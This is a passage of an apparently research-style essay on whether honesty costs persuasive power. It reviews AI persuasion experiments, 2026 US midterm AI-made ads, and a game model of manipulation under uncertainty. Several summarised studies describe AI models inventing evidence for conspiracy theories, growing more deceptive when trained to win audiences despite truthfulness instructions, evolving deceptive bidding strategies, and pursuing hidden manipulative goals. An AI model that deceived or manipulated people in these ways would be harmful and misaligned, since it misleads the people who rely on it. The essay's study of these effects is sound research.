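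The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. The more persuasive models made proportionally fewer false claims, with 41% of Claude's claims false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Three models are too few to show that lying backfires, but heavier lying clearly doesn't explain why some were more persuasive than others. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and lowered belief by 14.0 points.

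People also seemed more cautious about sharing a theory than about believing it. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When an AI promoted the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by at most 8.8. If real sharing follows the same pattern, a manipulator persuades more people to believe a theory than to spread it.

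### Do listeners make a manipulator pay?

In the conspiracy experiments, the AI lost no trust when its manipulation went undetected. Participants in the first experiment rated the AI's arguments higher when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. Their trust in AI rose in both cases, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the AI promoted a theory and by 0.37 when it argued against one. This may be partly because people had picked theories they half believed and liked hearing that they might be right.

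After the conversation, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them and used a second AI to rebut the first one's false claims. Participants then believed the theory 5.8 points less than they had at first, so a manipulator whose audience received such a correction would have done better to say nothing.

That penalty is larger than most real manipulators face. Everyone in the experiment immediately heard a correction of every false claim, whereas a rival campaign seldom knows what a chatbot told each voter in private. The shared cost, c, may therefore stay close to zero while a manipulation is hidden, then jump when it is exposed.

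### What do other kinds of restraint cost?

Honest advocates might also disclose that they are trying to persuade. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this on 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. An AI that argued against the theory lowered their belief by 10.9 points. It lowered belief by 9.1 points when participants knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds, and by 11.6 points when it was told to inform people and not to persuade them.

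Neither change made a detectable difference. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so openness might still reduce the effect by a few points. Only an instruction to persuade without evidence or reasoning clearly made the AI less persuasive. Under that instruction, the AI told more stories, appealed more to empathy, and lowered belief by just 3.8 points.

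Some other techniques that worry people have also proved less persuasive than feared. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the listener added only about 0.4 points on average. Recasting an argument in terms of other moral values did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

Covert persuasion did worse still in a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question,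 compared with 21 points for the one open conversation.

The twentyfold difference doesn't show that hiding an argument makes it twenty times weaker, because the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, while the open conversation was entirely about that subject. A hidden persuader gets fewer chances to make its case because it can't change the subject without giving itself away. But it doesn't need people's consent, whereas they can decline an open conversation about politics. A one-point shift could also decide a close vote if enough people used the same chatbot.

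Giving up speed may reduce persuasive power more than giving up lies. In the 2026 experiments, an AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Some of the debaters were then coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's length and pace, it became 4.2 points less persuasive and only tied with the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits, down from 37.

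Whether restraint requires an advocate to present claims more slowly is debatable. Thirty-seven accurate claims can all be relevant, and a listener is free to ask about any of them. But if she has no time to check them, thirty-seven inaccurate claims would have persuaded her about as much. Whether the method leads her toward the truth then depends on the advocate's honesty, because she can't catch false claims herself.

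A campaign that gave up AI altogether would lose about as much persuasive power. The same AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. It also raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years increased them by about 7 pence. A campaign can use AI without manipulating anyone, so one that avoids it in order to be honest may be giving up persuasive power unnecessarily.

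Besides lies and concealment, manipulation includes exploiting people's biases and emotional weaknesses. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. In their randomized experiment, 233 people made financial decisions, such as what to buy, and emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. They concluded that people are susceptible to manipulation by AI.

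Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) is much larger, with nine studies and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In one condition, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative cues. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without those instructions. They measured how often the model used the cues separately from how much it changed what people thought or did, since a model can manipulate often without doing it well. Because the goal was hidden in both conditions, the difference between them measures what the cues add to covert persuasion, not what an open and honest persuader gives up.

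### What happens when AI systems compete?

Experiments in which AI systems compete seem less encouraging. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another language model played the audience of 20 invented characters, who compared two messages, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that had won.

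"Moloch's Bargain" reports that a 6.3% increase in language models' sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. The models became more deceptive even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

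These percentages are easy to misread because the increases in deception are relative to low starting rates, and because in sales and elections the gain and the rise in deception come from different models or training methods. The table pairs the gain with the rise in deception for one of the two methods, in which the models also learned from the audience's comments. The gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored against its untrained version.

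| Task | Model | Gain | Deceptive messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception usually rose after training, but it can't explain most of the gain in sales. Only 2.6% of the trained Llama's pitches contained a detected misrepresentation. Even if each of those had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for less than half of Llama's 5.9-point gain. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. *Moloch's Bargain* is good evidence that training a model to win can make it less honest, but it doesn't show that honest models would have won much less.

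Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, come closer to claiming that. In their simulation, two AI agents bid for a contract. Each has private information about its abilities, costs and timetable, and the client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. After a session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its strategy. Some agents did this freely, while others were guided to be more honest or more deceptive.

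Agents without guidance became more deceptive and won more often. Even without explicit permission to deceive, Alibaba's Qwen saw its win rate rise from 8% to 44%, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 52% to 68%. Deceptive strategies also transferred better. When Ying and colleagues tried strategies from one scenario in nine others, Qwen won every time with a deceptive strategy and 67% of the time with an honesty-guided one. The honesty-guided strategy was still a large improvement over unimproved agents, which won 11% to 22% of the time.

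Ying and colleagues also conclude that honest agents could win only by putting in more rhetorical effort. Google's Gemini, for example, won every contract after honesty guidance, with a much higher "deception intensity" than agents without guidance. But the paper defines deception intensity as the number of distinct deceptive claims per session. Agents without guidance made fewer than four such claims per session, while the supposedly honest Gemini and Kimi made more than five and concentrated them in fewer turns. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how an honest bidder would do.

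Another of the paper's results even favours honesty. Before the agents had revised their strategies, some of them bid in longer sessions where they could question each other's claims. Six of the seven pairings had a lower win rate when the instructions allowed deception than when they didn't mention it, and the seventh had the same rate. The agents lied in most sessions either way, so this compares more deception with less, rather than with none.

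### Why do the results seem to conflict?

The experiments with people mostly test whether lies make a message more persuasive, while the competitions show which kinds of messages win. Lies can spread in a competition even if they add little persuasive power, as long as nothing removes them. If listeners respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are false, selecting the winning messages will favour those with more claims, including false ones.

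The 2025 experiments with human listeners had a similar result to the one with simulated audiences. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind, and used it to choose the open models' replies. This made the models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The simulated audiences probably exaggerate the rewards of lying. The customers in El and Zou's simulation never receive the product, and the client in Ying and colleagues' never finds out whether the winner could do the job. Neither can warn anyone else or refuse to deal with a liar again. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may miss the effects of reputation over time, which matter a great deal for AI sellers that have to keep their customers.

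El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more attractive to people too, but not that the false details were the reason. El and Zou ran no such check for elections or social media.

The kind of lie also matters, because a bidder lies about its own abilities, which the client can't look up. An agent that is bad at the job has no honest way to look like the best choice, so lying helps it a lot. It is in the same position as an AI that has to argue for a false conspiracy theory. Both kinds of experiment therefore suggest that manipulation helps persuaders most when their case is weak, and the experiments differ mainly in how many persuaders have a weak case.

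Repeated selection can also make a small advantage matter. Suppose half of all campaign messages start out manipulative, and campaigns copy messages in proportion to the votes they win. If each manipulative message wins 51 votes for every 49 an honest one wins, manipulative messages will make up 88% of the total after 50 rounds. An experiment with a single conversation could easily miss an advantage that small. The competitions don't show this build-up either, because Ying and colleagues' agents revised their strategies only once and El and Zou's models went through the training data only once.

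### What have the experiments not measured?

Hardly any of this evidence is about basic values. The closest study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), reports that short discussions with a chatbot changed how people judged violations of moral norms in four stories. The chatbots could make people more lenient or stricter, and the changes were, if anything, larger two weeks later. Their success in both directions suggests that it didn't depend on which judgement was better supported. But judging a few stories is very different from deciding whether animals matter morally, and the experiment didn't compare honest chatbots with manipulative ones.

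Honesty could give up more persuasive power in disputes about values than it did in the experiments on conspiracy theories. In those experiments, a rule against false claims held back the side that was wrong because that side had few true facts to use. But if two campaigns agree on what happens to hens and disagree only about how much it matters, both can be accurate, and the rule does little to favour the one that is right. Manipulation through fear or loyalty might then have more influence on which side wins.

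It is also unclear how much of the extra effect of lying lasts over a long campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which they could no longer distinguish from zero. If the extra effect of lying fades as quickly, a manipulator has to keep lying to keep its gains, and risks getting caught each time. A manipulator can avoid that problem by telling a single lie just before a vote.

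These experiments also don't show how often people would listen. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), leading chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But the chats could last more than eight minutes, while the ads, which were videos of human advocates, lasted 30 to 60 seconds. Participants were also paid to give both their attention, and most voters would close the chat. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks persuasive ability may be harder to turn into real influence than the experiments suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot, so the lack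 of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

When AI does reach people, it can affect more than their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier findings that effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act. Honesty gives up little persuasive power largely because information persuades well. If an advocate needs people to vote, and information doesn't get them to do it, honesty could give up more than the opinion ratings suggest.

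The effect of much stronger systems is the largest unknown. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from the 2025 experiments that ten times as much computing power in training would add only about 1.6 points of persuasion, and that improvements in later training could add more. Neither estimate separates honest from dishonest persuasion. A stronger system should find better true arguments for a good case, so honesty would give up less persuasive power. But it should also get better at choosing true facts that mislead, and at working out which listeners will never check.

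## What happened when one US party mostly avoided AI-made ads in 2026?

Unlike the participants in most persuasion experiments, voters in a real election hear both sides and can ignore either. In the 2026 US midterms, the elections for Congress halfway through a president's term, Republicans and their allies ran far more AI-made ads than Democrats did, and Democrats won both the House and the Senate. Their win doesn't show that restraint did them no harm, because ads were only one influence on the vote. Most Democrats also avoided only a particular technology, which isn't the same as avoiding manipulation.

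### How unequal was the use of AI?

The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) identified 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by late May, 20 of which had first appeared since the beginning of April. The September update, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), raised the number to 164, and the October release, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), put spending on AI ads at $137 million. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, gives the party split from the October count and notes that the group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 election cycle.

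| Count published in 2026 | AI ads | Spending | Republican side | Democratic side | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The party columns show shares of the ads, and independents and issue groups ran the rest. Republican-side ads rose from about 23 to 178, and Democratic-side ads from about 6 to 26. Democrats used AI much less, but their use still more than quadrupled in under five months. The gap in spending was a little wider than the gap in ads. Republican-side sponsors accounted for 83% of spending in September and, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026), 88% in October.

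These are minimum figures. The researchers looked for disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for AI visuals themselves, so they were more likely to catch an AI-generated senator than an AI-generated street in the background. If Democrats mostly used AI for unobtrusive production work, the count understates their share. The apparent fall in disclosure is also uncertain. In May the group had only just started checking ads itself and relied more on disclaimers and news reports, so part of the fall may have come from the group getting better at finding unlabelled ads.

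The parties were closer in their use of AI behind the scenes. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* cites a survey in which 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones used AI daily in their work. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Google's Gemini for coding and data analysis. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes a Democratic-aligned group that used AI to hold text conversations with voters in Wisconsin. These exchanges are more like the chatbot conversations that changed people's minds in experiments than any video is, but the ad counts don't include them.

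### Why did the parties differ?

Republican strategists mostly gave practical reasons for using AI. Joanna Rodriguez of the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, said it could save thousands of dollars and hours or days of work. *As Republicans embrace AI in campaigning, Democrats bet on a backlash* (Weigel, 2026) quotes the strategist Eric Wilson: "There's no prize for running an artisanal campaign." Republicans could also point out that several of their fakes used their opponents' real words, and that others were obviously jokes.

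Democrats who avoided AI-made ads had several reasons. Some operatives worried about privacy, and others about their own jobs or those of artists and camera crews. A candidate who had criticised AI's effect on workers would look like a hypocrite for using it, and Weigel thought AI imagery caused a backlash among progressives that it didn't cause among conservatives. Some Democrats also objected on principle. Julie Johnson, a Democratic representative from Texas, wrote a bill to let candidates sue over materially deceptive AI ads. She didn't much mind a rival's AI-generated ads that showed her face, but she objected to a fake image of her with Donald Trump.

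The mixture of motives matters because a party that expects voters to punish AI ads believes it loses nothing by avoiding them. Weigel described Democrats as waiting for that backlash. That restraint could end as soon as the ads seemed to work, while a party that refused on principle might keep refusing even after a few defeats.

Some Democrats did use AI. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted AI images that parodied Trump's. Jasmine Crockett, who ran in the Democratic primary for the Senate in Texas, used AI to make a crowd look bigger, as Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports. Andrew Cuomo, who had left the party to run as an independent for mayor of New York, appeared in an AI ad as a subway conductor and a window washer. The Democratic ad maker Julian Mulvey thought his party should use AI in its ads, and approved of California's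 rules against making opponents appear to say things they hadn't said. Republicans used AI against each other and against Democrats. In a Kentucky primary, one ad showed Representative Thomas Massie holding hands with two left-wing Democrats, and ads supporting Massie showed his challenger abandoning Trump in a foxhole.

### Were the AI-made ads manipulative?

Some of the AI-made ads were clearly deceptive. Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a video in which Senator Jon Ossoff seemed to say he had only ever seen a farm on Instagram, which Ossoff never said. Crockett's enlarged crowd is a milder case, but it could still mislead viewers about how much support she had.

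Other AI-made ads were harmless. Viewers can understand Cuomo's ad without believing that he washes windows. Mediaite's *Democrat's AI Campaign Ad Mocks GOP Rival for Taking Policy 'Prompts'* describes an ad by Esther Kim Varet, a Democrat running for the House in California, in which AI characters announce that they are fake and call her opponent almost as fake as they are. The comparison may be unfair, but the use of AI doesn't deceive anyone.

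Most of the disputed ads fall between these. During a government shutdown, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told a news outlet that "every day gets better for us". He didn't say it on camera, so the NRSC generated a video of him saying it with a smirk. Viewers who think the video is real learn what he said but get a false impression of how he said it, which may be what they remember.

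James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target of AI-made ads. The NRSC used AI to show him reading out his old social media posts, which were real. His opponent, Ken Paxton, later ran an ad in which an AI Talarico repeated remarks the real one had made about religion and gender identity. Gore (2026), in *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity*, found that some of the remarks were missing their context. Leaving out context doesn't require AI. Dearmore (2026), in *Fact-checking Ken Paxton's Senate campaign commercial*, found that an earlier Paxton commercial used six clips of Talarico speaking and misrepresented all of them by cutting important context.

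Satire is harder to judge when it rests on a disputed claim. Another Paxton ad showed Talarico at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis to include six genders. Rahmanan (2026), in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, compares such ads to internet memes, whose absurdity attracts attention. Few viewers would mistake the scene for real footage, but it could still give them a distorted idea of Talarico's views. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*, similarly concluded that a conservative nonprofit's AI ads skewed his words and positions.

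The number of AI ads is therefore a poor measure of manipulation, since some of the 220 were honest or harmless and an unknown number of misleading ads used no AI. Voters may not distinguish between using AI and deceiving people either. In a poll that Greenwood reports, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% said the same about generating a voice that sounds like the campaign's *own* candidate. If people act on those answers, a campaign that uses AI honestly will face much of the same backlash as one that uses it to deceive.

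### Can a campaign profit from saying it avoids AI?

Talarico made his restraint part of his campaign. He told CBS News that he wouldn't use AI in political advertising and that "every ad that we put out is made by human beings" (*James Talarico says Ken Paxton is "lying to the people of Texas"*, 2026). His ads carried the disclaimer "Made by humans, not AI".

The no-AI disclaimer is a weak signal of honesty because a manipulator can use it too. A commercial would still qualify if a human editor had cut the context out of six quotes. But the promise is specific, and breaking it would embarrass a candidate who had accused his opponent of lying with AI. Keeping it also means giving up the savings that Republicans valued. In a clip posted by Raw America (2026), Talarico says he doesn't have to use AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". That fits the experimental finding that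 honesty is the smallest disadvantage when the facts are on your side, though any candidate would claim to have the facts on their side.

Campaigns have reason to avoid disclaimers saying that an ad uses AI. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes an experiment by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, in which disclaimers made viewers trust an ad less but pay more attention to it. The distrust could hurt the sponsor and the extra attention could help it, so the overall effect on votes could be negative or positive.

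Earlier research had suggested that the sponsor would lose. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) describes an experiment with two labels. One, based on Michigan's rules for deceptive ads, used the word "manipulated", and the other, based on Florida's rules for all AI-generated ads, named artificial intelligence. People who saw the Michigan label or no label generally assumed that someone had edited the video, and they didn't think of AI unless the label mentioned it. A general AI label can therefore make people suspicious of an honest ad, while a label about manipulation at least addresses deception.

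If labels reduce trust, campaigns that use them are at a disadvantage against those that don't. That may be one reason only 27% of the AI ads carried a label, though many states don't require one. A campaign that doesn't label a fake may also avoid the penalty for getting caught. Even labelled fakes may bring only a light penalty. In one, the NRSC showed Roy Cooper, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in North Carolina, outside a women's bathroom and used the disclaimer for another joke at his expense: "AI Slop, obviously Roy Cooper has much tinier hands."

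Campaigns exposed for using deepfakes faced little penalty early in the race. Weigel called the backlash to the Schumer video "brief and minor" and observed that Democrats eventually stopped complaining. Some operatives still warned that deepfakes could make voters think the people behind them were dishonest. Deepfakes may also hurt campaigns that never used them. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt what is real.

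### Did restraint cost Democrats votes?

Talarico beat Paxton, and Democrats took both chambers. AI ads were therefore not strong enough to overcome everything else, but the results can't show whether the ads won Republicans any votes.

The main difficulty is that Democrats had other reasons to do well. In the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022, the president's party lost House seats 18 times. Republicans held the presidency in 2026, and Erika Franklin Fowler, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, noted that Trump's approval ratings were low nationally. Suppose this moved the average race 5 points towards the Democrats and AI ads moved it 1 point back. Democrats would gain 4 points and their restraint would look harmless, though it might have lost them seats decided by less than a point. If the ads had instead provoked a backlash worth 1 point, Democrats would gain 6. Either result would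 look like a good year for Democrats, and nobody knows exactly how well they would have done without the ads.

Differences in spending also complicate the comparison. Between 28 September and 11 October, advertisers spent $267 million supporting Republicans in Senate races and $196 million supporting Democrats. In Texas, the Democratic side accounted for only 27% of the spending in those two weeks, so Talarico won despite being heavily outspent as well as avoiding AI. His win is no better evidence that AI is useless in elections than that money is. Paxton's own campaign spent almost nothing on ads in most of September, when outside groups paid for 82.5% of the advertising in the race, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). Voters annoyed by an outside group's ad may not blame the candidate for it.

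AI ads were also a small part of the campaign. The researchers found $137 million in spending on them over the whole cycle, less than a third of what both sides spent on Senate races in those two weeks. Even a fairly effective kind of ad might not visibly change national results at that scale.

Groups also didn't place the ads at random. They tend to advertise in close races. If Republicans sent their most aggressive ads to places where they feared losing, their results there would be bad even if every ad had helped. AI video was also new, so its effect in 2026 may be a poor guide to later elections. Voters could get better at dismissing it, or its makers could learn what works.

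Some ads may have had a purpose other than winning votes. FiftyPlusOne speculates, from the experience of one mayoral campaign, that AI videos serve mainly to go viral among the candidate's existing supporters, which can bring in donations and followers. Such an ad could lose a few local votes and still leave the campaign better off. More than two weeks after the midterms, Amos (2026) was still asking in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* whether the ads had been effective.

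Older research on attack ads gives some reason to doubt that the AI-made ads were effective. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) combined the results of 111 studies. Attacks were more memorable than positive messages and taught people more about the campaign, but there was no reliable evidence that they won votes. They made people like both the target and the attacker less. They didn't reliably reduce turnout, but slightly lowered people's trust in government and their sense that they could influence it.

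In the hen game, that would mean a g close to zero and a small loss of trust. That loss isn't quite the same as c, though. If people trust the government less but vote as before, the attacker has damaged something everyone shares without losing votes, so the damage won't deter the next attack. The comparison with AI ads is also imperfect, because many attacks are accurate, and an average over all of them could hide a few dishonest ones that worked very well.

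### What would a proper test need?

A proper test would separate the use of AI from the use of misleading content. Researchers could make four ads from one real quote by a candidate.

| | Quote in context | Context removed |
|---|---|---|
| **A narrator reads the quote** | Accurate, no AI | Misleading, no AI |
| **An AI version of the candidate reads it** | Accurate words, AI | Misleading, AI |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of misleading people, and comparing the rows that of using AI. Researchers would need to test the AI ads with and without a label, because an unlabelled ad might mislead people about whether the candidate had spoken on camera. They would also have to decide at random who sees which ad, and measure votes rather than immediate reactions. Ballots are secret, so they would have to ask people how they voted or compare official results between areas.

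Such a test would have to be very large. Suppose misleading ads raise vote share by 1 percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that by the usual statistical standard, a simple comparison of individual voters would need about 39,000 people in each group. Even a test that randomized all 210 US television markets would reliably detect only effects of about 1.5 points or more, if the swing between elections typically varies by 4 points from one market to another. Researchers could detect smaller effects by pairing similar markets or repeating the test over several elections.

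Even then, they would know only how an ad performs on its own. To estimate g and c, they would also have to vary what the other side does, showing some voters a misleading ad and an honest reply, others two misleading ads, and others two honest ones. They would need to track both candidates' votes and check afterwards whether people still believed genuine footage.

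## What should an advocate do who may be wrong?

In the game between the hen campaigns, each campaign wanted its own side to win. But a campaigner who joined because she cares about hens might instead want the *correct* view about cages to win. She thinks her view is correct but knows she could be mistaken. If she is, manipulating voters helps the wrong side.

A simple model shows how much this doubt should matter. Suppose there are two views, exactly one of them is correct, and she gives her own view probability p of being the correct one. The other numbers are assumptions, because nobody has measured them:

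- If both sides are honest, the correct view wins with probability h = 0.7.
- If only one side manipulates, its view wins with probability m = 0.9, whether or not it is correct.
- If both manipulate, the result is a coin toss.

The table shows the correct view's chance of winning. The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted for an advocate who is 80% sure her view is correct.

| | If her view is correct | If her rival's view is correct | Overall, p = 0.8 |
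|---|---|---|---|
| **Both are honest** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| **Only she manipulates** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| **Only her rival manipulates** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| **Both manipulate** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

### How sure must she be to manipulate first?

Manipulating an honest rival's audience raises the correct view's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.9 if the advocate is right, but lowers it to 0.1 if she is wrong. The possible loss is three times the possible gain, so manipulating first beats an honest contest only if she is more than three times as likely to be right as wrong. In symbols, the condition is pm + (1 − p)(1 − m) > h, which here becomes 0.1 + 0.8p > 0.7, or p > 0.75.

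The threshold depends on how reliable honest debate is and how strong manipulation is.

| | Lone manipulator wins 80% | Lone manipulator wins 90% | Lone manipulator wins 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct view wins 60% of honest contests** | 67% | 63% | 60% |
| **Correct view wins 70%** | 83% | 75% | 70% |
| **Correct view wins 80%** | Never worth it | 88% | 81% |

If manipulation never failed, the threshold would equal h. She would in effect be picking the winner herself, so she would only have to ask whether she is a better judge than an honest debate. She needs more confidence when manipulation is weaker, so AI that strengthens manipulation lowers the confidence an advocate needs, even if she learns nothing new about hens from it.

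The model treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. *The Philosopher as Moral Activist* (2020) recommends that philosophers who might cause serious harm by publishing an idea weigh their confidence in it against the consequences of being right and of being wrong. If a mistaken ban on cages would be three times as bad as a mistaken failure to ban them, the campaigner would have to be more than 90% sure that a ban is right. But if a mistaken failure to ban them were six times as bad, she would need to be only 33% sure, and could end up manipulating people into a view she thinks is probably false. Her rival may make an equally alarming case that a ban would ruin farmers. Both sides of an important dispute usually believe the stakes are high, so high stakes are a poor excuse for being the first to manipulate.

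### What if the rival is already manipulating?

If her rival manipulates and she stays honest, her view wins with probability 0.1 and his with probability 0.9. If her view is correct with probability p = 0.8, the correct view wins with probability 0.26, compared with 0.5 if she also manipulates.

Her doubt matters less here because manipulating in reply only makes the contest even. That raises the correct view's chance of winning by 0.4 if she is right and lowers it by 0.4 if she is wrong, so she only has to think she is more likely right than wrong. An advocate who is 60% sure should therefore not manipulate first, but on these numbers the correct view has a better chance if she manipulates in reply. The model doesn't address whether she may deceive voters to achieve that.

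She also has to be right about whether her rival is manipulating. If she is 60% sure of her view, manipulating helps only if she thinks there is more than a 60% chance that he is. If she is 70% sure, a 20% chance is enough. Fairly confident advocates could easily start a round of manipulation by mistaking an honest rival for a dishonest one.

The gap between the two thresholds shrinks if being right helps a manipulator a little. Suppose a lone manipulator wins 95% of the time when right and 80% when wrong, perhaps because listeners check a few claims. The threshold for manipulating first then falls from 75% to about 67%, and the threshold for replying in kind rises from 50% to 60%. At p = 0.8, the correct view would win with probability 0.35 if an honest advocate faced a manipulator, compared with 0.5 if both manipulated.

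### Why can confident opponents agree on a pact?

Suppose the two rivals are each 80% sure of being right, though they can't both be. If they want the correct view to win, they should both prefer mutual honesty, which gives that view a 70% chance, to mutual manipulation, which gives it a 50% chance. This is true however confident either of them is.

Even advocates who only want their own view to win can agree to debate honestly, as long as each thinks their view is more likely right than wrong. If the true view wins an honest debate 70% of the time, an advocate who gives their view a probability p of being right expects to win with probability 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p). This is 0.62 at p = 0.8 and more than half whenever p is above 0.5. One of the advocates is mistaken about their chances, but they only need to agree that honest debate favours the truth.

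Two advocates may both want the pact and still break it. If each is 80% sure, the four outcomes in the first table form a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather manipulate, whether the other is honest (0.74 against 0.70) or manipulates (0.50 against 0.26), although neither is selfish and both want the correct view to win. If both were between 50% and 75% sure, they would instead be in an assurance game, where each prefers to be honest as long as the other is.

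An honest rival may also start manipulating once he notices what she is doing. If he does so early enough to even the odds, her manipulation has lowered the correct view's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5. At p = 0.8, manipulating first is worthwhile only if the chance of such a response is below about 17%. Even an advocate who was certain of being right should hold back if her rival is more likely than not to respond this way.

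### How far should she trust her own confidence?

An advocate who feels 90% sure of her view expects the correct view to win with probability 0.82 if she manipulates first. But if people who feel that sure about such questions are right only 60% of the time, the true probability is 0.58, which is worse than under honest debate. If she thinks she is equally likely to deserve her confidence or to be one of those people, her overall probability of being right is 75%, and she gains nothing by manipulating.

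If two equally confident advocates disagree and exactly one is right, the correct view wins half the time whether one of them, picked at random, manipulates or both do. So a rule that lets people manipulate whenever they feel sure enough would lower the correct view's chance of winning from 0.7, when neither manipulates, to 0.5, even though each person who followed the rule would expect to raise that chance.

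*Considerations for growing the pie*, a LessWrong forum post, gives similar advice about power. It recommends thinking of yourself and your friends as well-meaning "epistemic peers", people about as well placed to judge as others, rather than as "the champions of truth and goodness". If the campaigner also sees her rival as a peer, and has no special reason to trust her own side, her p should be close to 0.5.

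In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2013) also points out that other people's beliefs are evidence about what we should believe, but he sees a problem when only one side adjusts. In his example, Alice thinks there are about 180 countries and Bob thinks there are about 210. If their joint decisions average their views, they use 195, which happens to match the US State Department's count. If Bob moves to 195 out of modesty and Alice doesn't move, they use 187.5, which is less accurate. Tomasik concludes that Bob should hold his ground as long as Alice holds hers.

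This resembles one-sided restraint, since the modest person's concession benefits the stubborn one. Tomasik says this is one reason he sometimes states views more strongly than he holds them, which is mild exaggeration. An honest alternative is for Bob to say that his own evidence pointed to 210 and that after hearing Alice he would estimate 195, so that the group doesn't count her evidence twice.

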